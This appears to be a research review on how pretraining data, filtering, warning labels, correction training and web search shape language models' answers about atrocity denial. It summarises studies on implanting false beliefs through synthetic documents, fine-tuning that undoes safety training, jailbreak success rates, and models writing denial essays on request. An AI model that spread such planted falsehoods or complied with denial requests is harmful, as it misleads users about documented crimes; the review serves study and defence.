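| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one that had not, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes, worked best when the model had a clear internal representation of toxicity to steer away from. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had almost no effect on this ability.

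Ordinary fine-tuning produced a gain of under two points. The gain was large with training on preferred and rejected answers, which is closer to what developers of commercial chatbots do. Li and colleagues also tried to trick the strongly steered models into giving harmful answers, and succeeded 46% of the time with the C4 model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

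In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
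|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The model trained on the cleanest data did worst. A final version also had a warning tag scattered through its harmful training text, and at answer time the program avoided wording likely to be followed by that tag. This lowered the rate to about 8%.

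These differences appeared only after the mathematics fine-tuning. Before it, every model refused nearly everything. The experiment therefore shows how easily further training can undo good behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how a chatbot behaves at release.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed up with the same kind of model in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varying when the rewritten and tagged text first appeared. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe straight after pretraining. It also answered 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 12.7% for the model that had the added material from the start. Both scores are poor, and the added material may have helped simply by being educational.

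Maini and colleagues trained their cleanest model on only the safest pages, a much more drastic selection than removing denial alone. Their examples of text that needed rewriting include an archive's page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. That page documents an atrocity without promoting it. The cleanest model had therefore lost history as well as hateful text, so the experiment can't show whether removing denial while keeping historical accounts would backfire.

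### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their results seemed to conflict with those of Maini and Li. Filtering had made their models safer, but in the other two studies, models trained on cleaner data were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. They also tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones.

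O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the explanation is a distinction between knowledge and propensities. Knowledge, in this sense, is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents removes it. A propensity, such as a tendency to write insults or to try to comply with a harmful request, requires no particular fact, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. They present this as speculation, and nobody has tested it on a subject that involves both knowledge and propensities.

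Denial involves both knowledge and propensity. The cyanide readings in the Leuchter report and the number 271,000 are knowledge, and a thorough filter could probably keep a model from learning them. The propensity to endorse them is more diffuse. It might come from a habit of agreeing with the user, from conspiracy theories about other subjects, or from antisemitic text that never mentions the Holocaust, and a filter based on a list of denial publishers would not remove these.

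Deletion could thus produce a model that has no information about the Leuchter report but still tends to agree with a confident user who describes it in a question.

However, unlike toxicity, which is a way of speaking about any subject, denial makes factual claims that conflict with other facts. A model that has learned a great deal about Auschwitz from documents and testimony has grounds for rejecting Leuchter's conclusion even if his argument wasn't in its training data. For well-documented crimes, knowledge of the history can therefore probably replace much of what Li and colleagues' models needed to learn from 4chan, but it can't for a camp about which the model has learned almost nothing.

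Removing denial publishers' sites from a corpus seems unlikely to weaken a model's rebuttals much, provided the developer keeps the pages that quote and answer the publishers' claims. Removing those pages as well would be a serious mistake.

### Does a warning label work?

A developer might instead keep the denial pages and put a warning on each. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a closely related experiment that used invented facts rather than denial.

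The researchers chose 24 false facts and, for each one, had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the others in this section, on the documents for one fact at a time, mixed with ordinary web pages. The resulting models often applied the false claim in practical tasks and defended it over several rounds of debate with another model.

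Next, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document. One version stated that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and a longer version also identified which parts were false. The model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked directly, but the warnings did little or nothing to stop training from implanting the more plausible false facts. They did weaken belief in what the researchers call egregious falsehoods, which contradict basic science or history, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

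The claim that there were no gas chambers at Auschwitz probably counts as egregious for a large model, because so much of the model's training text contradicts it. Leuchter's mistaken argument about cyanide looks more like what Slocum and colleagues call a subtle claim, one that is technical and sounds plausible until somebody examines it. A false death toll for a little-known camp might be even easier to implant. If these guesses are right, warning labels would work best on the claims that a model is already least likely to accept.

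The false facts began to take hold at somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, all about one claim. The 500 hypothetical denial pages in Dolma would come to about 300,000 tokens, spread over many claims and mixed into 3 trillion tokens of other text. That is probably far too little to change what a model says about Auschwitz. Less denial text may be enough to change what it says about a small camp, because the model has less to unlearn. Earlier research cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that when training texts disagree, models tend to follow the claim that appears more often or comes from a more trustworthy-looking source, and deniers use footnotes to make their texts look trustworthy.

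Training on unlabelled falsehoods may also make a model worse at recognising falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity marks a statement as false. The original model averaged 0.534 on a false fact and 0.007 on a true one. After training on documents that asserted the false fact, the model scored 0.006 on it, about the same as on a true fact. It scored 0.324 on other false facts that it had not trained on. That is still a clear signal, but it is well below the original model's, so the training may have weakened the model's detection of falsehoods in general.

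### Training on the answer

Training on false claims paired with corrections gives a more hopeful result. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, collected 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had found false and paired each with a correction. They fine-tuned four models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on a mix of these pairs and 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. The false claims made up 5% of the examples.

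On 200 false claims that the models had not seen, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed. One of the models, Mistral 7B, also tried other doses:

| Share of false claims with corrections | False claims rejected | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9 |
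| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2 |

The claims covered politics, health and science. When Raza and colleagues trained only on health claims, the model rejected 84.2% of new health claims but only 61.8% of political ones. A model trained to reject vaccine myths might therefore reject some atrocity denial, but training it to reject denial specifically would probably work better.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The comparison model had no fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from the ordinary questions rather than the corrections, although the steady rise with the dose of corrections suggests that they mattered. More seriously, the test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected every statement would score 100%.

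That would be a fault in a chatbot that discusses the Holocaust, because deniers also use true statements. Under Communist rule, an inscription on a memorial at Auschwitz gave the death toll there as four million. Historians now estimate about 1.1 million. Deniers cite the correction as proof that the total of six million is inflated, but historians never derived that total from the memorial's figure. A model that has learned to reject anything deniers say might wrongly defend the figure of four million.

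The most likely reason that Raza and colleagues succeeded where Slocum and colleagues' warning labels mostly failed is that their models had to predict different text. Slocum and colleagues trained their model to reproduce the whole false document after a brief warning, while Raza and colleagues presented the false claim and trained the model to answer it. Slocum and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. When the team trained a model on conversations about a false fact, the model believed it less if they excluded the user's messages from the text it had to predict.

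A model that trains on a web page rebutting denial learns to predict both the denier's claim and the evidence against it. Nobody seems to have measured how much evidence must accompany the claim for training on the page to do more good than harm. A developer could avoid the question by keeping the quoted claim as context and training the model to predict only the rebuttal.

Maini and colleagues' rewriting is another way to remove propaganda while keeping the subject, and they twice mention the Holocaust as a subject that it should preserve. But they did not test their models' knowledge of the Holocaust, and one of their examples is worrying. The original page about the Duluth postcard gives the city, the year and the number of victims. The part of the rewritten version that they print leaves out all three, and has a parent tell a child that some people long ago "did very hurtful things to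 others", partly because of "a lack of understanding".

An answer to a denier depends on those details. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that did the rewriting, could add a disclaimer to a page about cyanide at Auschwitz, but it might misstate how deeply cyanide penetrates brick. That would add a false rebuttal to the corpus, and deniers are quick to exploit such mistakes. Historians' existing rebuttals would be safer material, and a developer could give them extra weight by repeating them during training.

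Most developers may not have reached this choice yet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering personal data and sexual content out of the pretraining corpus, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Under that policy, a denial article with no obscene words would probably stay in the corpus, without a label or a rebuttal.

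## Tests of models answering from memory across different atrocities

Training experiments have used small models or invented facts. Researchers can also test finished models on deniers' claims without web search. These tests show whether models handle some atrocities worse than others, but not which texts a model learned from.

### Four atrocities, five languages

Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this kind in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, and measured atrocity denial directly. They wrote nine questions on each of four cases: the Holodomor, the Holocaust, the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. Most of the questions put a denial claim to the model, such as that the West had invented the Holodomor or that Vietnam had carried out the Cambodian genocide. Both claims are false. Soviet grain seizures starved millions of people,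 and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia until a Vietnamese invasion drove it out in January 1979.

The researchers asked every question in English and in one other language. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 11 November 2024 and again on 3 March 2025. Each model had to answer yes or no and justify its answer. The researchers compared each yes or no with an answer that experts had agreed on in advance, and read the justification only when the model's answer was wrong. Two of the Khmer questions came in two versions, one with the standard word for "Vietnamese" and one with a common slur, which brought the total to 370 answers.

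The models got 37 wrong, or 10%.

| Case | Wrong in English | Wrong in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 1 of 45 | 1 of 45 (Ukrainian) |
| Holocaust | 2 of 45 | 3 of 45 (German) |
| Rwanda | 5 of 45 | 5 of 45 (French) |
| Cambodia | 2 of 45 | 18 of 55 (Khmer) |

The paper gives inconsistent counts of the answers about Rwanda, but the total leaves ten mistakes, which matches the individual answers it describes. The repeat test in March gave the same yes-or-no answer in 96% of cases.

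The models did worst on Cambodia, but only because of their answers in Khmer. In English, they made the same number of mistakes about Cambodia as about the Holocaust. These numbers are small, however, and two mistakes in 45 answers are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

An overall score of 90% is only about 15 percentage points higher than a program would get by answering "no" every time, because "no" was the right answer to about three-quarters of the questions.

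### Few of the mistakes were denial

Of the 17 wrong answers on atrocities outside Cambodia, eight were about Théoneste Bagosora, an army colonel whom many people consider the mastermind of the Rwandan genocide. The question was whether the international tribunal had convicted him of conspiracy to commit genocide. It had convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy. Deniers cite this as proof that nobody planned the killing, although the same tribunal convicted Jean Kambanda, the prime minister during the genocide, of conspiracy after he pleaded guilty. A model that wrongly answered "yes" erred in the opposite direction from denial, by overstating the case against Bagosora.

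Llama gave the other two wrong answers on Rwanda. It answered, in English and French, that Tutsi forces had committed atrocities against Hutu refugees in Zaire in 1996–97, and that whether these were genocide was debated. Ulloa and colleagues concede that this is not inaccurate. A UN inquiry concluded in 2010 that a court might find that some of those killings were genocide.

Gemini made two mistakes on the Holodomor. In Ukrainian, it said the famine had affected Ukraine in the same way as other Soviet republics, but then explained why Ukraine's situation was unique. In English, it put the death toll above ten million by including victims from outside Ukraine.

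The five wrong answers on the Holocaust were a mixed bag:

- Mixtral and Llama, asked in German, rejected the word "genocide" for the killing of Europe's Jews in 1930–1950. Mixtral seems to have objected to the German term, which some writers consider too weak, and Llama to the dates.
- Llama accepted in English that the Red Cross had reported only 300,000 deaths in the camps, though it added that critics consider the figure far too low. The Red Cross never compiled such a total.
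- Gemini called the figure of 80,000 dead at the Majdanek camp exaggerated, in both languages. In German it preferred 78,000, which is a historian's published estimate. In English it claimed that many historians consider 80,000 too high and that only half of the dead were Jewish. The museum at Majdanek puts the toll at 80,000, including about 60,000 Jews.

Gemini's English answer on Majdanek is the only one of the 17 that clearly minimises a crime.

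The Khmer answers were much worse. Llama blamed the genocide on Vietnam and repeated the slur from the question. Other answers portrayed the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes, or blamed the killing on a "bad faction" within the movement. The killing was not the work of a rogue faction, since a UN-backed tribunal convicted the movement's senior surviving leaders.

Mixtral could barely answer in Khmer. It left answers blank or wrote things like "Angkor Wat". It gave at least six of the 18 wrong answers, because six of its Khmer answers changed from wrong to right in March 2025. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that Mixtral had improved at Khmer, but the version they list is a fixed release, so chance or a change at the company hosting it seems more likely.

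The published answer key also gives "no" as the right answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although the tribunal found that it did, as the paper itself reports. This is probably a misprint, because if "no" had been the scored answer, at least four of the five models would have had to deny that genocide in English to make as few mistakes as they did.

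### HistoricalMisinfo

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test called HistoricalMisinfo. It pairs a factual account with a "revisionist" one for each of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. A language model wrote 11 prompts per event, in formats such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post.

"Revisionist" here means any distortion that a government or movement has promoted, which is far broader than atrocity denial. The dataset includes Holocaust denial, but also the Soviet cover-up of the 1957 nuclear accident at Kyshtym and China's official account of its 1979 war with Vietnam. The researchers left out Turkey, so Turkish denial of the Armenian genocide is presumably missing. No professional historian took part. The paper gives no separate score for atrocities, but the data is public,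 so somebody could calculate one.

Three other language models judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if it endorsed the revisionist account, treated both accounts as equally valid, or softened the facts. On a sample of 30 answers, the judges agreed with the majority of five human raters 86% of the time.

The researchers tested five mid-sized models, mostly from 2025, first with neutral prompts and then with prompts that pushed for the revisionist account.

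| Model | Failed, neutral prompts | Failed, leading prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, very few answers presented the revisionist account as true. Such answers made up 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures (roughly one in 1,000 of all its answers) and 4.2% of Mistral's (roughly one in 75). Most failures were euphemism, omission or false balance. These matter too, because they can mislead people without stating anything false, as when a museum label calls a massacre "unrest".

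Failure rates varied widely with the requested format. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches failed most often, while fact checks, data records and textbook chapters failed least. Some of the difference comes from the task itself, because a debate prompt calls for arguments on both sides.

### Writing denial on request

The leading prompts included instructions to do things like defend a country against "false accusations", so the failure rates of 81% to 97% mostly measure how often models follow such instructions.

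The same goes for *The Safety Divide*, a December 2025 report from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. In its tests, 17 open models produced harmful content in 14% of their answers to a request for Holocaust-denial material. The ADL detected harmful content partly by searching for words such as "murder" and "racist", which a good rebuttal of denial might also contain.

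A model can write denial on request even if its training data contains no denial sites. It only needs to have some idea of what deniers argue, which it could have learned from a rebuttal, and to comply with the request. In July 2025, for example, the Bosnian news site Detektor (2025) found that AI tools would write a school essay on the heroic role of Ratko Mladić at Srebrenica, but when asked directly whether he was a hero, they answered that he was not. Mladić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces there, and a UN tribunal convicted him of genocide.

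In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They measured the model's internal activity on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. False claims that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model maintained them 14% of the time.

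The result was very different for a version trained on bad medical advice, a method known to make models malicious in general. Its readings for statements that denied atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators rose by 0.28, more than for any other kind of false statement. The readings may track how plausible a statement seems rather than anything like belief. Still, the training examples were about medicine, so a model can shift towards denial without being trained on any new denial text.

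### Is scarce training text to blame?

The usual explanation for the Cambodian results is that models were trained on too little text. That could mean too little text about Cambodia or too little in Khmer, and the evidence for these two possibilities is quite different.

The models didn't struggle with Cambodia in English, which suggests that the problem isn't too little text about Cambodia. HistoricalMisinfo, which tests only English, has results consistent with this. Its failure rate was 11.8% for Cambodia and 11.4% for Germany, though the Cambodian figure is based on just two events.

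The best evidence that models do worse on events with little coverage is Guinea, where 38.4% of answers across 50 events failed. However, some of those failures may come from gaps in the models' knowledge. In one example from the paper, a model asked for a museum label about the Kyshtym accident invented a burst dam, a serious error that did not come from Soviet propaganda.

A shortage of Khmer text is a more plausible cause. Ulloa and colleagues cite estimates that Khmer makes up 0.12% of web content, against 0.44% for Ukrainian, 1.8% for German and 20.4% for English. But Ukrainian answers were as good as English ones, so accuracy doesn't simply rise with the amount of text. A model may need some minimum amount of text in a language to follow the question properly.

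Models also struggle in Khmer on subjects unrelated to atrocities. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) asked open models ordinary school questions and estimated the share of answers that passed their filters and were correct, complete and properly written. The share was 30% in Khmer and 68% in Japanese for Gemma-4-31B, and 2% and 38% for Qwen3-30B. The comparison is rough because the Khmer and Japanese questions were different, but the gaps are large.

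Poor Khmer could explain why several answers reproduced the narratives of Cambodian nationalists instead of containing random mistakes, because the questions already contained those narratives. A model that processes a question poorly may just repeat it. One question asked whether the regime would have helped Cambodia "had not a few minor things gone wrong", and Mixtral's answer nearly repeated it. Repetition can't explain everything, since ChatGPT referred to a faction within the regime that its question didn't mention.

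### Safety training, national stories and real disputes

Developers may also have given their models more training on the Holocaust than on other atrocities. Ulloa and colleagues think the Holocaust is probably the best safeguarded of the four cases, but they did not test this. Their results give the idea little support, because the models did slightly better on the Holodomor than on the Holocaust.

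Safeguards may also be weaker outside English. In March 2026, researchers for ADL's *Lost in Translation* asked GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about antisemitism and the Iran war. Every model rejected antisemitic premises less firmly in Persian than in English. The test didn't cover atrocity denial, and some answers cited web pages, so they didn't come purely from memory. ADL's explanation is that Persian text repeats antisemitic tropes more often than it challenges them. That would be an effect of training text, but the test can't distinguish it from an effect of English-centred safety training. The same ambiguity affects *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of older chatbots. It reports that Bard added moral judgments on massacres of Poles four times as often in English as in Russian.

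According to Detektor, early AI tools avoided questions about Srebrenica or sometimes denied the genocide, but by July 2025 ChatGPT affirmed it unequivocally. International courts had ruled on Srebrenica long before these tools existed, so a sudden increase in reliable text seems unlikely to have caused the change. Better assistant training is a more likely cause, although ChatGPT may also have searched the web.

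The content of the training text in each language may matter as much as the amount. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports near-perfect agreement across languages on the Holocaust in Romania, but Hungarian answers differed from the consensus on a demographic question tied to national history. In *Same question, different history* (2026), which covers disputes over credit rather than atrocities, 11 models put forward different claims depending on the language of the question. Euronews (2026) describes a similar language effect in a test that included the false claim that the 2022 Bucha massacre, in which Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians, was staged.

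However, a government's denial doesn't always appear in models' answers. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), ChatGPT and DeepSeek named the Ottoman government as the perpetrator of the Armenian genocide, despite a century of official denial. This result comes from a single question asked in English.

Some "wrong" answers reflect real disputes. When asked in Khmer, Claude answered that "genocide" was not entirely correct for the Khmer Rouge's killings because they did not target a particular ethnic group. This answer omitted the important fact that the Khmer Rouge tribunal found genocide against the Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority. But most of the victims were ethnic Khmer, and the tribunal did not class their deaths as genocide.

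The scoring can also reward false certainty. The answer key classified the Holodomor as a genocide, and so did all ten answers, although historians still disagree about whether it was one. The yes-or-no format doesn't let a model answer "disputed".

Poor Khmer probably explains most of the Cambodian gap, and disputed or tricky questions probably explain most of the Rwandan one. The effect of safety training has not been measured.

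### A test that could separate the causes

Ulloa and colleagues never asked about the Holocaust in Khmer or about Cambodia in German, so they could not tell whether the atrocity or the language caused the differences in the answers. A better test would cover every atrocity in every language. If models also failed on the Holocaust in Khmer, the language would be the main problem. If they answered well about the Holocaust in Khmer but failed on Cambodia, the cause would have to be something specific to Cambodia, such as nationalist text in Khmer or a lack of safety training on the subject.

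Several additions would narrow it down further:

- Ordinary history questions in each language, matched for difficulty, would show how much of the error has nothing to do with atrocities.
- Open models come in versions from before and after assistant training. If only the later version handled the Holocaust better than Cambodia, assistant training would be the likely cause.
- With Olmo 3, researchers could count the training pages about each atrocity in each language instead of guessing from the size of the web.
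- Historians could sort the questions into settled and disputed ones beforehand, and let models answer "disputed". They should also include true statements that deniers like to cite.

Nobody seems to have rerun either test on 2026 models. Khmer answers would probably be better now. In Loem and colleagues' study, a native speaker mostly ranked answers from GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 above those from two small open models, though the answers were about school subjects rather than denial.

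A test that asked 20 questions about each of four atrocities, ten times in each of five languages, would produce 4,000 answers per model. Generating them would cost little, and most of the expense would be in finding historians who can read the justifications in Khmer. They would also read the justifications for correct answers, which Ulloa and colleagues did not examine.

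## Obscure camps and massacres, where denial sites can fill the search results

A chatbot with web search can look up a massacre instead of relying on what its model learned in training. But if the search finds little reliable information (a "data void"), the chatbot may base its answer on a denial site.

### What a data void is

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches where little relevant material exists, or only bad material. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. Anybody with an agenda could have put a new website on that page with a little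 effort. Fewer than 3% of Bing searches led anyone to the second page, so the first page was nearly all that people saw.

A search can also return few reliable pages because of its wording, even when the subject is well covered. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston in 2015, had written that his radicalisation began when he typed "black on white crime" into Google and reached the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. There was plenty of reliable writing about crime in the United States, but almost nobody except white supremacists built web pages around that phrase.

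After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and the search results became more varied. White nationalists then switched to "white victims of crimes by blacks", which led people to racist pages again. Golebiewski and boyd conclude that removing bad pages isn't enough, because new ones can easily take their place unless somebody publishes good material for the same search terms.

### Why denial produces data voids

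Deniers write at length about technical details that a historian may cover in a paragraph, such as the ventilation of one crematorium at Auschwitz. Historians can be brief because documents and witnesses have settled what happened there, while deniers hope that one technical puzzle will make the whole record look doubtful. The denial handbooks from the Committee for Open Debate on the Holocaust include whole volumes on single camps, among them Belzec and Chelmno, where the SS murdered hundreds of thousands of people with engine exhaust.

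Some of this effort is deliberate. The Forward's *Google ‘Did the Holocaust Happen’* quotes a user of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront who urged every white nationalist "with a bookish bent" to become an expert on the subject.

Deniers also coin phrases. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who spread new terms across many websites, more to build an "ecology" of pages around each term than to promote any one site. "Holohoax," a word deniers invented, could work this way. If a teenager sees it in a meme and searches for it, a museum page that never uses the word is at a disadvantage in the results.

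Makhortykh notes in *Algorithmic Auditing, the Holocaust, and Search Engine Bias* that the Holocaust involved more than 44,000 sites of incarceration. In February 2020 his team had 200 automated agents run an image search for "Holocaust" on six search engines and examined 50 images from each. On every engine except Bing, more than half of the pictures of camps showed Auschwitz. None showed Sobibor, Chelmno or Belzec. The team measured the visibility of images, not denial or the number of web pages. But if three of the main killing centres can be missing, a small labour camp has very little chance of appearing.

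### "Did the Holocaust happen", December 2016

On 11 December 2016, The Guardian reported that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a Stormfront page listing ten supposed reasons why it didn't. German records, perpetrators' confessions and survivors' testimony all show that it did. The Stormfront page ranked above an FAQ from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, and Mic's *Google "Did the Holocaust happen" and a neo-Nazi website* found other denial sources on the first page of results.

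This void depended on the wording of the search, since few historical subjects have a greater number of reliable pages than the Holocaust. Sullivan reports in *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged* that people typed that question about 300 times a day, while they searched for "holocaust" about 15,000 times a day and got no denial sites at the top. Museums explain what happened during the Holocaust and have less reason to write pages about *whether* it happened, which is the question deniers want to discuss.

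Google was slow to act, and its first fix didn't hold:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2016 | The result was unchanged. Google said that algorithms ranked pages by their relevance to the query. |
| 20 December | Google announced changes to its algorithm. The US museum's page rose to the top in some searches. |
| Later that week | Stormfront fell to the second page of results. |
| 27 December | Stormfront returned to the first page, below the museum. |
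| 10 January 2017 | Denial pages were back at number one, both for this query and for "is the Holocaust real". |
| April 2017 | Google announced broader changes to how it ranked and evaluated results. |

The first response comes from Quartz's *Google has no intention of removing a Holocaust-denier from the top*, and the January relapse from Mic's *Did the Holocaust happen?*. Google didn't ban Stormfront. Roberts (2016) reported in *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm* that the company preferred to make changes that would work across many searches rather than demote individual websites.

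It is unclear how much the December change achieved. Barry Schwartz, another search journalist, saw no evidence of any change and suspected a publicity exercise. Sullivan thought Google had made a real fix, but a rushed and weak one. News coverage of the problem also altered the results by adding new pages to them. At times Stormfront fell to second place only because Sullivan's own article had outranked it.

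Google made more substantial changes in April. It estimated that about 0.25% of its daily searches returned offensive or clearly misleading content. It gave the people who evaluate its results more detailed examples of hoaxes and unsupported conspiracy theories to flag. Google uses their ratings to judge whether a change to its algorithm is an improvement, but the ratings don't change where individual pages rank. Google also adjusted its ranking signals to favour authoritative pages, and cited the December denial results as an example of what it wanted to prevent.

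Sullivan then searched for "was the Holocaust fake". According to The Outline's *Bad answers*, he found three denial results in Google's top ten and six in Bing's, though Google was still introducing its changes.

### Later audits of search engines

The most thorough later test found that Google had become much better at handling denial. In May and June 2022, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic content selection in Switzerland*, used 48 automated agents to enter 14 German queries about the Holocaust. Half of the queries signalled an interest in falsehoods, such as "Hitler was right". Student coders read the pages in the top ten results.

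Under 1% of Google's results for Holocaust queries promoted falsehoods, compared with around 5% for a matching set of COVID queries. For the German phrases for "gas chamber lie" and "Holocaust lie", between 80% and 100% of the results refuted denial. Both slogans are famous enough that journalists and educators have written about them at length, so they are no longer data voids. The remaining falsehoods appeared in results for "Hitler was right" and "exaggerated Holocaust victims", where they never exceeded 10%.

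These results are encouraging, but they may overstate Google's performance. Germany, Austria and Switzerland all punish Holocaust denial, so there is probably less of it to find in German than in English. More importantly for obscure camps, none of the queries named one. The closest was the German word for "concentration camp".

Results can be much worse on other search engines and in other languages. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2022), in *Memory, counter-memory and denialism*, searched four engines for "Holodomor", the Ukrainian famine. For the Cyrillic spelling, the Russian engine Yandex returned 15 different pages in February 2020, five of which denied the famine was a crime, and 13 in May 2021, four of which did. Soviet officials seized grain and stopped starving Ukrainians from leaving their villages to look for food, but some denial claims blame natural causes. "Holodomor" is a well-known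 term, so a lack of reliable pages can't fully explain these results. The researchers think that Yandex may give more weight to what users click on, and that it often favours pro-Kremlin media.

Some people want search results like these. Williams and Carley (2025), in *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines*, collected 1,218 comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board that compared at least three search engines. Yandex ranked first most often, in 322 comments. One user complained that Google returned fact-checkers and suggested searching for "Holocaust fake" on both Google and Yandex.

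A chatbot's user normally doesn't choose the search engine or see the query. If the engine handles denial badly, users may get denial material they never looked for.

### One query about a little-known camp

Semlin, also known as Sajmište, was a camp across the river from Belgrade. In the spring of 1942 the SS murdered more than 6,000 Jews from the camp, mostly women and children, in a van that piped its exhaust into the sealed cargo compartment. Harald Turner, who headed the German military administration in Serbia, called it a "delousing van" in a letter, using the quotation marks himself, and wrote that it would finish clearing the camp in two to four weeks. A real delousing van could not have done that. In 1953 a court in Cologne convicted Emanuel Schäfer, who had commanded the security police in Belgrade, for his part in the killings.

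Now suppose a denier publishes a long article claiming that the van really was for delousing, while a museum publishes a general history of the camp. Both pages and all the numbers below are made up for this example. Real searches also draw on good histories of Semlin.

A user asks a chatbot, "Was the Semlin gas van really just for delousing?"

When the chatbot rewrites the question as a search query, it could drop the user's suspicion and search for "Semlin gas van", or keep it and search for "Semlin delousing van". Either query would be a reasonable summary of the question.

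**Matching words.** Many search systems score pages with a formula called BM25. A simplified version adds up the following for each word in the query:

w × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, and w is the word's weight, which is the natural logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. If one page in 2,000 contains "delousing", its weight is ln 2,000, or about 7.6. The fraction levels off as f grows, so using a word 20 times counts only about twice as much as using it once.

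| Word | Weight | Times on museum page | Times on denial page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semlin | 8.5 | 10 | 5 |
| delousing | 7.6 | 0 | 20 |
| van | 3.0 | 5 | 20 |
| gas | 2.3 | 5 | 3 |

For the search "Semlin gas van", the museum's page scores 26.1 and the denier's page scores 24.9. For "Semlin delousing van", the museum's page scores 22.0 and the denier's page scores 37.1, mostly because "delousing" is a rare word that does not appear on the museum's page and so adds nothing to its score.

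**Matching meaning.** A second method can find pages that use different words. A model converts the query and each page into long lists of numbers, q and p, which represent what the text is about. The system then calculates their similarity:

q · p / (|q| |p|)

Texts on closely related subjects score near 1. This may help the museum, because "gas van" and "delousing van" occur in similar discussions. But the score measures similarity of subject, not agreement or truth, so a denial article arguing that the van was for delousing is also a very close match for a question about whether it was.

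Suppose the system divides each word score by the highest word score for that query, then averages the result with the similarity score.

| Query | Page | Word score | Similarity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semlin gas van | Museum | 26.1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Semlin gas van | Denial | 24.9 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Semlin delousing van | Museum | 22.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Semlin delousing van | Denial | 37.1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

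One word in the rewritten query has changed which page comes first.

If the museum added a sentence about Turner's letter that used the words "delousing van" once, its word score for the second query would rise from 22.0 to 29.8. Its combined score would rise to 0.80, assuming its similarity score stayed the same. The museum would still score below the denier, but the gap would be less than 60% of its original size.

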